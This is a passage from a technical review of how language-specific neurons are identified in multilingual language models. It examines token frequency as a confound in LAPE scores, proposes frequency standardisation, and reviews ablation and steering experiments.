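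A rougher comparison, between the SeaLLMs3 and Qwen2.5 models, gives the opposite result. They have the same architecture, and the total counts for the two 7B models are almost the same, 4,050 and 4,101. All four Southeast Asian languages have more neurons in SeaLLMs3 than in Qwen2.5: 108 against 56 for Indonesian, 131 against 71 for Malay, 216 against 86 for Vietnamese and 267 against 164 for Thai. Quechua, Swahili and Tamil have fewer. If more training data lowered a language's count, the Southeast Asian languages should have fewer neurons in SeaLLMs3.

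This would be evidence against the token-frequency explanation if the models differed only in their share of Southeast Asian text. They probably differ in other ways, since the French count is also three times as high in SeaLLMs3 and the Portuguese count is nearly five times as high. A better test would be to save copies of one model at several points during further training on a language, then run LAPE on each copy with the same text and activity floor.

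### Differences in firing rate

LAPE's single activity floor favours languages on which neurons generally fire more often, and Rahmanisa and colleagues provide some evidence that firing rates differ between languages. For each language, they counted the neurons whose activation was above zero for every sentence in the sample. Gemma 2 2B had 3,995 of these always-active neurons for English, 6,592 for French, 14,061 for Quechua, 14,225 for Swahili and 21,817 for Tamil. The sentences were translations of one another, so topic can't explain the differences in these counts.

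If firing rates affect the LAPE counts, Quechua should have the largest excess of LAPE neurons in the models where it also has the largest excess of always-active neurons. Dividing the Quechua counts by the French ones gives these ratios:

| Model | Always-active neurons, Quechua ÷ French | LAPE neurons, Quechua ÷ French |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 3.1 |
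| SeaLLMs3 1.5B | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| SeaLLMs3 7B | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The two ratios fall together in the first five models. Gemma 2 9B doesn't fit this pattern, but its first ratio is calculated from only 35 and 29 neurons. The results for Swahili are similar. Differences in firing rate may therefore explain why the low-resource languages stand out in some models and not in SeaLLMs3, though six models from three families are too few to establish this.

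Rare tokens are one possible cause of the higher firing rate. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest another. They hypothesize that neurons fire more often on low-resource languages because of the languages' "perceived difficulty". In Llama 3 8B, they found that neurons fired most often on the Uralic languages, Finnish and Hungarian, and least often on Indo-European ones.

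If difficulty alone determined the neuron counts, Swahili would probably have the highest. Xu and colleagues tested word translation into Hebrew, Japanese, Tagalog and Swahili. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 got 26% to 39% of the words right in Swahili and 43% to 70% in the other three languages. Finnish and Hungarian also have long words with many endings, which tokenizers tend to split into many pieces. Neurons that respond to word fragments could therefore fire more often on these languages, even if the fragments are common.

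Xu and colleagues also warn that text a model understands poorly may activate neurons for unfamiliar or noisy input. Rahmanisa and colleagues were surprised that Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, three low-resource languages from different parts of the world, share some language-specific neurons in SeaLLMs3 7B. Neurons for unfamiliar input might explain this overlap, but neurons that respond to rare tokens would also produce it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could put common words in a meaningless order, which makes text unfamiliar without making its tokens rare.

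### Main training languages and distinctive scripts

Chinese has 196 neurons in the 7B Qwen2.5 model, compared with 109 for French, 75 for Portuguese and 56 for Indonesian, and the order is the same in the smaller Qwen model. If models processed their main languages with shared neurons, the Chinese count should be low. Rare tokens don't explain the high count either, because Chinese tokens should be fairly common in Qwen's training data. Script is a better explanation, since Japanese is the only other language in the comparison that uses Chinese characters.

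Script doesn't explain all the counts. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with 12 languages that have small or moderate amounts of training data. Georgian, Macedonian and Nepali each have a script that none of the other languages use. These three would have the most neurons if script determined the counts, but Georgian had the fewest (1,150) and Macedonian the second fewest (1,743). Nepali had a high count (4,625), but two Latin-script languages, Welsh (6,020) and Icelandic (5,033), had more.

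Korean also has a low count among the 21 languages at the study's 5% cutoff, so Georgian might rank higher at 1%. Token frequency could help explain the low counts if the tokenizer splits Georgian into common bytes and encodes Macedonian with pieces learned from Russian. Only token counts for the two languages could confirm this. The paper suggests that the low counts reflect differences in linguistic complexity and in how much language-specific signal the text samples contain.

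### Changing the comparison languages

Maltese and Afrikaans appear in both the 12-language study and the earlier 21-language one. The model, the 5% cutoff and the rule for the activity floor are the same in both, but the counts are not:

| Language | Among 21 languages | Among 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 5,043 | 3,015 |
| Afrikaans | 3,803 | 2,581 |

These are falls of 40% and 32%. The average count per language rose from about 2,600 to about 3,100 in the smaller set, so a general shortage of neurons per language does not explain them. Relatedness does not explain the fall for Afrikaans either. The smaller set omits Dutch, the closest relative of Afrikaans, so neurons that respond to both languages should look more specific to Afrikaans, which would raise its count.

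Rare tokens could explain both falls. Among 21 languages, many with plenty of training data, a neuron that responds to rare tokens can fire mainly on Maltese, Afrikaans and a few others. Most languages in the smaller set may have many rare tokens, so the same neuron would look less selective there.

The two studies also used different text collections, which may account for part of the change. A general difference in firing rate could also contribute, because each study computes its own floor. If neurons fire more often on low-resource languages, a set of such languages has a higher floor, and fewer Maltese neurons exceed it. Repeating the 12-language selection on the earlier text with the floor from the 21-language study would show how much of the fall comes from the floor.

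## Recomputing the score with token frequency held constant

If languages differ in their mix of common and rare tokens, one remedy is to compare them as if they all had the same mix. Epidemiologists routinely do this with age. A retirement town has a higher death rate than a student town even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. Epidemiologists therefore compute the death rate in each age group and average these rates using the same weights for both towns, a method called direct standardisation. The same method can be applied to a neuron by grouping tokens by frequency, computing how often the neuron activates in each group, and averaging these rates using the same weights for every language.

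No published study appears to have recomputed LAPE this way, so the procedure below is a proposal and its examples use invented neurons.

### The standardised score

1. Count how often each token occurs in the model's whole training corpus and sort the vocabulary into frequency bands.
2. For each neuron, language $k$ and band $b$, compute $g_k(b)$, the share of that language's tokens in the band on which the neuron is active.
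3. Choose one set of band weights $s_b$ that add up to one, and use it for every language. The average of the languages' own mixes is a natural choice.
4. Compute each language's frequency-standardised activation probability:

$$\tilde{p}_k = \sum_b s_b\, g_k(b)$$

5. Compute LAPE from these values. Recompute the activity floor from them too, then select neurons as before.

Here all languages share the same weights, whereas in the earlier mixture formula each language had its own. Any remaining difference between languages must therefore come from how the neuron responds within the bands.

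In the earlier example, 60% of tokens are rare in one language and 5% in each of six others, so the average share of rare tokens is 0.90/7, or about 12.9%. A neuron active on 90% of rare tokens and 2% of others, whatever the language, has a standardised activation probability of 0.90 × 0.129 + 0.02 × 0.871, or 0.133, in all seven languages. Its score rises from 1.42 to ln 7, the maximum. A neuron active on 60% of one language's tokens and 1% of each other language's, among both rare and non-rare tokens, keeps the same activation probabilities, so its score stays at 0.47.

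| Neuron | Rare and other tokens, seventh language | Rare and other tokens, each of the other six | LAPE | Standardised LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to frequency only | 90%, 2% | 90%, 2% | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| Responds to language only | 60%, 60% | 1%, 1% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Responds to both | 90%, 40% | 30%, 2% | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| Responds to one language's rare tokens | 90%, 2% | 2%, 2% | 0.79 | 1.54 |

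The last neuron distinguishes the seventh language only on rare tokens, so its score depends on how much weight those tokens get. It would score 0.88 with half the weight on rare tokens, but with 5% it would score 1.81 and look almost unselective. Setting the weights from the training corpus would therefore work poorly for a model like Llama 2, because nearly all the weight would go to tokens common in English. Reporting the score under two or three sets of weights, along with the activation probabilities in each band, would reveal such neurons.

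LAPE selects a fixed share of neurons, so the total will be the same before and after standardisation. It is more useful to report the share of the originally selected neurons that drop out, compared with the turnover between two halves of the text, and the number that still score below the original cutoff.

### Where standardisation fails

The most serious problem arises when a language has no tokens in one of the frequency bands. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals. The second hospital's death rates are 20% higher than the first's for both adults and elderly patients, but it admits no children. With weights of 25% for children, 50% for adults and 25% for the elderly, the first hospital has a standardised rate of 15 deaths per 100 admissions and the second has 12. The second hospital appears 20% better because children add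 nothing to its total. Rescaling its two remaining weights to add up to one raises its rate to 16, but that is only about 7% higher than the first hospital's rate.

The same thing can happen with tokens. If an English sample contains no tokens from the rarest band and the researcher enters a zero for that band, a neuron that responds to rare tokens will look inactive in English and therefore selective for other languages. Rescaling the weights helps only partly, as with the hospitals. It is safer to use only the bands that contain tokens from every language and to report how much of each language's text this excludes.

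Holding token frequency constant sometimes leaves out nearly everything of interest. If only one language has rare tokens, a neuron that responds to rare tokens in general produces the same data as one that responds only to that language's rare tokens, and no choice of weights can separate the two. Adding another low-resource language with equally rare tokens can separate them.

Nicholl and colleagues propose another way to avoid empty groups. They first predict each patient's risk of death from all the relevant characteristics, then standardise over bands of predicted risk, which are easier to fill than thousands of combinations of age, sex and diagnosis. Ten risk bands ranked 146 English hospitals almost exactly as 25 did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. For a neuron, one could similarly predict activation from token frequency, length and position in the word, using all languages together,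 and then group tokens into bands of predicted activation. This would need a separate model for each neuron, so it would suit a few thousand selected neurons better than a whole network.

Errors in the estimated training frequencies cause a different problem, because they can leave part of the frequency effect in the standardised score. Suppose the researcher overestimates the seventh language's share of the corpus and so puts half of its rare tokens in the wrong band. The frequency-only neuron then seems to be active on about 40% of that language's "other" tokens, compared with 2% in the other languages. Its standardised score is 1.70 instead of 1.95, so standardisation removes only about half of the frequency effect. Selectivity that remains after standardisation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to language, unless the result holds under several plausible training mixtures.

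Bands with few tokens add noise. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* used 100,000 tokens per language, so a band with 0.1% of the English sample would hold 100 tokens, and a neuron active on 2% of them would fire about twice. With weights like those in the example, these 100 tokens could receive 13% of the weight in the English value.

Random errors also bias LAPE downward. If a neuron is really equally active in every language, any error makes its shares uneven and lowers its entropy. Picking the lowest 1% of several hundred thousand neurons will then favour those with large errors.

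In *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018) use simulations to support their advice against reporting a standardised rate based on fewer than ten events in total. Even with ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly under half the rate to slightly over twice the rate. Their formulas assume independent events, but a neuron's activations within one document are related, so resampling whole documents would give more realistic intervals. Requiring a minimum number of distinct tokens per frequency band would also help, because 100 occurrences of the same three tokens provide little evidence about rarity.

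### Regression, matching and permutation

Logistic regression avoids bands altogether. For each neuron, a researcher could fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{active})}{1-P(\text{active})} = \alpha_k + f(\log \text{token frequency})$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a separate level for each language and $f$ is a smooth curve that all the languages share. The fitted model then predicts each language's activation probability on a standard mix of tokens, and LAPE follows from those predictions. In a study of thyroid disease in older people, Roalfe, Holder and Wilson (2008), in *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression*, obtained estimates similar to those from direct standardisation, with smaller standard errors.

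The smaller errors depend on the shared curve. If a language has no very rare tokens, the model's estimate for them relies on the assumption that frequency affects the neuron the same way in every language. This would be wrong for the neuron that responds to only one language's rare tokens. Letting the curve differ between languages removes the assumption but brings back the problem of empty bands.

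A quicker check is to divide a neuron's observed activity in each language by the activity expected from its pooled rate in each band. The frequency-only neuron has a ratio of one in every language. Epidemiologists call this indirect standardisation, although Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang (2026), in *Indirect standardization*, argue that the name is misleading because the two methods are mathematically identical. In practice the methods use different weights, and indirect standardisation takes them from each language's own mix, so the ratios are not strictly comparable between languages. In another example from Nicholl and colleagues, two hospitals with identical death rates for high-risk and low-risk patients have ratios of 1.05 and 1.12 because one treats more high-risk patients. The ratios are useful for screening neurons, but they shouldn't replace activation probabilities in LAPE.

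A stricter method is matching. A researcher could compute activation probabilities only on tokens that two languages share, such as Malay and Indonesian, and give each token the same weight in both. Token identity and frequency would then be exactly equal, so any difference in activity must come from the surrounding text. Matching discards every token that belongs to only one language, so it can't be used to compare Thai with Tamil.

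A permutation test can test whether a neuron's activity depends on language once token frequency is known. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a local version that shuffles values only within groups that share the same value of the confounder. For LAPE, this would mean shuffling the language labels among the tokens in each frequency band and recomputing the ordinary score, perhaps a thousand times. Each language keeps its mix of common and rare tokens, so the shuffled scores show what that mix alone would produce.

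For the frequency-only neuron, the shuffled scores would cluster around its actual score of 1.42. For the language-only neuron, they would cluster around 1.75, far above its actual 0.47. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for continuous confounders that doesn't require bands. To preserve the relationship between the label and the confounder, it makes some permutations more likely than others. It needs a good estimate of that relationship, which here is the probability of each language given a token's frequency.

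The size of the gap between actual and shuffled scores is more informative than the p-value. With millions of tokens, even a trivial difference between languages will be statistically significant, and activations within a document are correlated, which makes the test too lenient. If all 352,000 neurons in the smaller Llama 2 model are tested, about 3,500 would also pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance, as many as LAPE's 1% quota selects.

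### What published controls hold constant

Published controls address concerns other than token frequency. One control in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests whether the damage from changing selected neurons merely reflects how far their activations were moved. Changing the same number of random neurons in each layer, by as many standard deviations, raised the loss on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but this control can't separate the effect of language from that of frequency, because random neurons differ from selected ones in their response to both.

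The shuffling experiment by Verma and colleagues comes closer, because it leaves the tokens, their frequency and their script unchanged. It used about 1,000 examples per language from each of three datasets, and the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

Activation probabilities barely changed when the text was shuffled, which fits a frequency account and a vocabulary account equally well. Shuffling keeps the same tokens, so it doesn't remove the input for a neuron that responds to rare tokens or for one that responds to Thai characters. The result does count against the explanation that selected neurons fire when the model is uncertain, because shuffled text is harder to predict.

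The overlap for Chinese, Japanese and Thai may also be high because these languages don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would leave their sentences almost intact. Korean and the Cyrillic-script languages do use spaces and were also very stable, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Verma and colleagues' romanization test has the opposite weakness. It changes script, token splitting and frequency all at once, so any of them could explain the typical overlap of less than 0.3. The researchers also romanized all the non-Latin languages before running LAPE again, which removed the scripts that had set the languages apart. A neuron's entropy depends on its activity in every language, so romanizing the other languages could also change which neurons LAPE selects for a given one.

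The experiment used two versions of romanized text, one with diacritics and one without, and these also shared only a limited number of selected neurons. Both versions use the Latin alphabet, so a change of script can't explain the difference. But removing diacritics changes which tokens appear, and probably how common they are.

Romanized languages also had almost no overlap with English, which Verma and colleagues take as evidence that romanized text occupies a separate region of the model's representations. The low overlap is partly due to unequal set sizes, because the Jaccard similarity of two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. For example, *Language Arithmetics* reports 61 English neurons and 781 Hindi neurons for Llama 3.1 8B at the 1% cutoff, so their similarity could not exceed 0.08 even if every English neuron were also a Hindi one.

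Verma and colleagues respond to the objection that tokenization explains their result by noting that the overlap between native and romanized text stays low in the middle layers, far from the input. It peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. This shows that the difference persists beyond the early layers, but a model could carry information about token frequency into the middle layers just as it carries information about script. Comparing the tokens' training frequencies before and after romanization would answer the objection more directly. If the frequencies hardly changed for some language, the low overlap in that language would be good evidence against token frequency as the explanation.

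Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost exactly. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token of 30 sentences and their paraphrases in five Gemma 3 models. The feature sets for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing within a script, which gave a similarity of 0.54. The similarity between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

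The two studies examine different things, which may be why this looks like the reverse of the romanization result. Karne includes every active feature, most of which may have nothing to do with language identity. Verma and colleagues compare only the units that LAPE selects, which are most likely to depend on script. A model could represent meaning similarly in both scripts and still have separate neurons for each script.

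Karne also checked tokenization as a possible confound. The number of tokens differed by only one or two between scripts on average, and this difference had no meaningful relationship with feature similarity (r = 0.055, p = 0.188). Karne concludes that tokenization can't explain the findings, but the check doesn't cover frequency, since two sentences of twelve tokens each can differ greatly in how rare those tokens are. Karne also says that Serbians use the two scripts about equally in everyday life, which doesn't establish that the training data contain equal amounts of each. Tokens in Serbian Cyrillic may also be common because Russian uses them.

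Serbian could still provide one of the best tests of the frequency account, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Some words will consist of common tokens in Cyrillic and rare tokens in Latin, and others the reverse. A neuron that fires on rare tokens in both scripts responds to rarity, while one that fires on Cyrillic text whether the tokens are common or rare responds to the script.

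### Designs that vary frequency deliberately

The circuit study by Bayat Makou and colleagues is a good model for such an experiment because they deliberately varied token frequency while keeping the task fixed. Besides the four matched frequency bands described earlier, they had a fifth, rarest band with only 97 lowercase words. That was too few to match without shrinking the other bands, so they analysed it separately.

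They also measured how much circuits varied within a frequency band by drawing three new sets of words from each band and extracting a circuit from each set. In Pythia 410M, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.446 between circuits from the same band and 0.430 between circuits from different bands. Without the same-band figure, the cross-band figure would look like strong evidence that rare and common words need different circuits. The overlap between two LAPE selections likewise needs to be compared with the overlap between selections from two samples of unaltered text.

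Next, they tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Depending on the model, connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The equivalent test for a supposed Hindi neuron would measure its activity on equally rare tokens in Tamil, Georgian and English.

Finally, they checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit analysis detected the difference. A researcher could test frequency standardisation similarly by adding simulated neurons to the real activation data, some responding only to frequency and others only to language. If the procedure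 fails to tell them apart, its results for real neurons would be weak evidence.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a similar confound in a different neuron score. Researchers often count a neuron that fires for unrelated concepts as evidence of superposition, in which a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons. But a neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank may be responding only to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design that varied whether the pair shared a word and whether it shared a meaning. Across nine models and 407 ambiguous words, sharing a word produced more overlap in neuron activity than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, the similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

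A two-by-two design would work for LAPE as well, with common and rare tokens from each of two languages. A neuron's activation would differ between common and rare tokens in both languages if it responds to frequency, and between the languages in both frequency bands if it responds to language. A neuron that stands out in only one of the four groups responds to a combination of the two, which a single averaged score can hide.

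Ait Hou and Hwa also corrected the original score by subtracting an estimate of how much word form inflates it. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across all layers. The share could be much smaller or larger for LAPE. Their correction requires text in which people have marked the meaning of each word, whereas standardising LAPE requires only token counts.

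### Does the adjustment remove a real effect?

Standardising by token frequency may remove part of the effect of language that the score is meant to measure. A confounder, as usually defined, does not lie on the causal path between the factor under study and the outcome, but token frequency arguably does. A language's share of the training data helps determine how rare its tokens are, and their rarity may then determine which neurons fire. On this view, rarity is part of how the model processes Tamil, and adjusting for it is like comparing the health of smokers and non-smokers after adjusting for lung damage.

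This view has some support. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that limited exposure in training may be one reason certain languages need more dedicated neurons. Liu and colleagues, who identified rare-token neurons, conjecture that models handle rare tokens through both specialised and distributed computation. If text in a low-resource language depends on neurons like these, they are important to the model's ability in that language, whatever else they respond to.

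The objection is right for some questions. Someone who wants to know which neurons are unusually active on Tamil text, perhaps to decide which parts of a model to train further, has no reason to adjust for token frequency. But calling a neuron "Tamil-specific" implies that it distinguishes Tamil from other languages, including those whose tokens are just as rare. If the neuron is equally active on rare tokens in Georgian and Welsh, it is not Tamil-specific, even if the model relies on it heavily to process Tamil.

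Ait Hou and Hwa answer a similar objection in the same way. They accept that neurons responding to the word "bank" are probably useful before the model resolves the word's meaning, and deny only that such neurons are evidence of superposition.

Standardisation also removes less than the objection suggests. It cancels a response to rarity that is the same in every language. The neuron that responded only to one language's rare tokens scored 1.54 after standardisation, still well below the maximum, and 0.88 when rare tokens had half the weight. If a model handles rare Tamil tokens differently from rare tokens in other languages, this should remain visible, provided the comparison includes other languages with equally rare tokens.

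The objection is strongest when no other language in the sample has equally rare tokens. If nearly all Khmer tokens are rarer than any others in the sample, the data can't show whether a neuron responds to Khmer or to extreme rarity, and an adjusted score would depend mostly on assumptions about how the neuron responds to equally rare tokens in other languages. It is then better to leave the score unadjusted and describe the neuron as active on rare Khmer tokens.

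## Testing selected neurons by intervention

Activation statistics describe when a neuron fires, but not how it affects the model's output. Researchers test this effect by ablation or steering. In ablation, they replace the neuron's activation, often with zero rather than an average. In steering, they set it to a value typical of some language and check whether the output switches to that language.

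### What each explanation predicts

If a set of neurons is specific to Vietnamese, ablating it should raise the loss on both common and rare Vietnamese tokens and have little effect on the loss in other languages. If the neurons respond to rare tokens, ablating them should raise the loss on rare tokens in every language, including rare English words. The table shows hypothetical increases in loss from ablating three kinds of neurons that LAPE might assign to Vietnamese.

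| Neurons respond to | Vietnamese, common tokens | Vietnamese, rare tokens | Indonesian, rare tokens | English, common tokens | English, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare tokens in any language | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rare Vietnamese tokens | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most studies report only one average per language, which hides these differences. Suppose 60% of Vietnamese tokens and 5% of English tokens are rare. Ablating the neurons in the second row then raises the average loss by 0.30 in Vietnamese and by 0.025 in English. If Vietnamese is compared only with English and similar languages, the neurons look specific to Vietnamese. Adding Indonesian to the comparison would correct this, provided a similar share of its tokens is rare.

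The earlier limit on ratios of activation probabilities has a counterpart for harm. Let $h(b)$ be the rise in loss on tokens in frequency band $b$, and assume that it is the same in every language and never negative. Language $k$'s average loss then rises by $\Delta_k = \sum_b h(b)\,w_k(b)$, where $w_k(b)$ is the band's share of the language's tokens, so

$$\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_k} \le \max_b \frac{w_j(b)}{w_k(b)}$$

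If no band is more than 12 times as common in Vietnamese as in English, frequency alone can't make the harm to Vietnamese more than 12 times the harm to English. No published study appears to have applied this limit.

Frequency-tracking neurons respond to the token being read, while rare-token neurons affect the prediction of the next token. A full test would therefore sort the losses by the frequency of the current token and by the frequency of the next one.

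Setting activations to zero tends to make LAPE neurons look language-selective, whatever they respond to. A neuron that fires on 60% of Vietnamese tokens and 1% of English ones is already close to zero on nearly all English text, so zeroing it can't change much there. Low harm to English therefore follows largely from LAPE's selection criterion, and the size of the harm to Vietnamese is more informative.

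### Ablating each language's neurons

Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed, except that zeroing either Chinese or Japanese neurons also affected the other language. The pattern held in four other model families. As they zeroed more French neurons in the largest Llama 2 model, performance worsened in French and, among the other languages, mainly in Spanish.

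These results count against the simplest frequency explanation. All six non-English languages are rare in Llama 2's training data, so the comparison isn't limited to languages with common tokens. If the six have similar mixes of common and rare tokens, ablating general rare-token neurons should hurt all of them about equally. Instead, the harm spreads from French to Spanish, which fits shared vocabulary better.

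The harm was less selective when the largest model wrote answers. Tang and colleagues asked it general questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column averages the answers' scores over the neuron sets of the five other non-English languages.

| Language of the question | No ablation | Random neurons ablated | Own neurons ablated | Another language's neurons ablated |
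|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

On average, ablating a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39, ablating another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63, and ablating random neurons made almost no difference. Some of the selected neurons therefore seem to matter for several languages. This is partly because LAPE assigns many neurons to more than one language, as with French and Spanish. But ablating Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.49, although the two languages are unrelated. Ablating neurons that respond to rare tokens in general could cause such a drop, as could ablating neurons that respond to Latin-script text outside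 English.

### Steering the output language

Llama 2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activations of the neurons selected for the question's language to their average values on text in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 0.87 to 0.99 for Chinese, from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese and from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian. Answer quality also improved in every language except Vietnamese.

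Token frequency alone doesn't easily explain why output switches to a chosen language. A neuron that promotes rare tokens promotes them in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Japanese alike, so it can't determine which language the model writes.

In this experiment, however, the question was already in the target language, so a general push away from common English tokens might have been enough, with the question determining which other language the model used. Switching to a language absent from the prompt is a stricter test, and Tang and colleagues give one example. They asked a question in Spanish, deactivated the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones. The model replied in fluent Chinese, apart from the first word, "Time", which was in English.

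*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* ran this kind of test on a larger scale, with up to 200 text samples per language. For LAPE, it zeroed the source language's neurons and set the target language's neurons to their average values. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

- From French, Spanish, Indonesian, Japanese or Vietnamese into Chinese, the output was in Chinese 65% to 91% of the time.
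- From other languages into English, the switch almost always worked. The paper notes that these models tend to fall back on English anyway.
- From English into other languages, the switch worked only 0.5% of the time on average, and never for Chinese.

The first result is good evidence that the Chinese set contains information specific to Chinese. The source text wasn't in Chinese, and a preference for rare tokens wouldn't explain why the model produced Chinese rather than Korean or Thai. The paper attributes the failures from English mainly to neurons with low activations on English, which LAPE doesn't select.

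But steering tests a whole set of neurons at once. LAPE assigned 715 neurons to Chinese in this model. If 100 of them were enough to switch the language, the experiment would succeed even if the other 615 responded to rare tokens. Ablation has the same limitation, so researchers have to test smaller subsets to learn about individual neurons.

### Dividing the LAPE selection

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares LAPE's neurons with those chosen by its own method, which uses the whole distribution of activations. Selectivity is again the rise in loss that ablating the neurons causes in their own language, divided by the rise it causes in the other languages, calculated from unrounded values.

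| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Number | Rise in loss, own language | Rise in loss, other languages | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Chosen by LAPE alone | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 4.95 |
| Chosen by the new method alone | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |

About 78% of LAPE's neurons are in the weak group. There are more than three times as many of them as the 989 shared neurons, but they did less than half as much harm to their own language and about sixteen times as much harm to other languages. In SmolLM3, selectivity was 239 for the shared neurons and 3.06 for the weak group.

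The limit derived above implies that frequency alone could produce a selectivity of 203 only if some frequency band were at least 203 times as common in one of the languages as it is, on average, in the others. That is implausible unless the bands are very narrow. A selectivity of 4.95 requires a ratio of only about five, which is plausible for languages with different amounts of training data. The weak group's behavior is therefore consistent with that of neurons that respond to rare tokens.

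That doesn't prove it consists of such neurons. Chinese and Japanese provide another explanation for part of it. LAPE assigned 1,586 neurons to these two languages, while the new method found only 274 specific to either one, because it classified many as shared by both. So at least about 1,300 of the 3,598 neurons are probably ones that LAPE assigned to Chinese or Japanese. If they respond to characters that both languages use, ablating them will harm both languages, which lowers the selectivity even if frequency has no effect. Some of the remaining neurons may have little influence on anything.

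To control for the size of the change, the paper also intervened on random neurons, which did little harm and harmed all languages equally. This control is not conclusive, because the paper ran it for the neurons chosen by its own method, not for those chosen by LAPE alone.

### Why perplexity and task scores disagree

If the selected neurons are important to a language, ablating them should also lower scores on tests in that language. The evidence on this is mixed.

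In *CRANE*, Le and Li zeroed the LAPE neurons in Llama 2 7B for one language at a time (English, Chinese or Vietnamese) and tested each modified model on multiple-choice questions in all three languages. Each of the nine scores changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and by less than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 38.3%. When GPT-4o graded open-ended answers, zeroing LAPE neurons had a smaller effect than zeroing random ones in five of nine comparisons.

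Le and Li's own method, which selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, had much larger effects. Zeroing its Vietnamese neurons cut the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3% and the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%. Many of these neurons therefore seem to affect more than one language.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which involves finding the exact words in a passage that answer a question. The table gives accuracy on XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers on XQuAD, before and after the researchers zeroed the test language's LAPE neurons.

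| Task and language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.8 | 80.5 → 79.2 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 → 74.4 | 76.1 → 74.9 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 → 68.5 | 66.8 → 66.9 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 → 32 | 39 → 13 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 → 23 | 38 → 22 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 → 33 | 47 → 14 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing raises perplexity but doesn't significantly degrade task performance. That holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where exact matches fell by 9 to 33 points. They report no random control for these ablations, but they also zeroed mostly different neurons chosen by another method, and XQuAD scores changed by no more than five points. This rough control makes it less likely that zeroing any set of neurons would have done the same damage.

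*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* also found that replacing the activations of LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with their averages over the other languages lowered accuracy in the neurons' own language. Accuracy fell by 2.75 points on multiple-choice reading questions and 6.96 points on maths problems, while the average change in other languages was less than one point. The largest fall was 23.6 points, for maths in Japanese.

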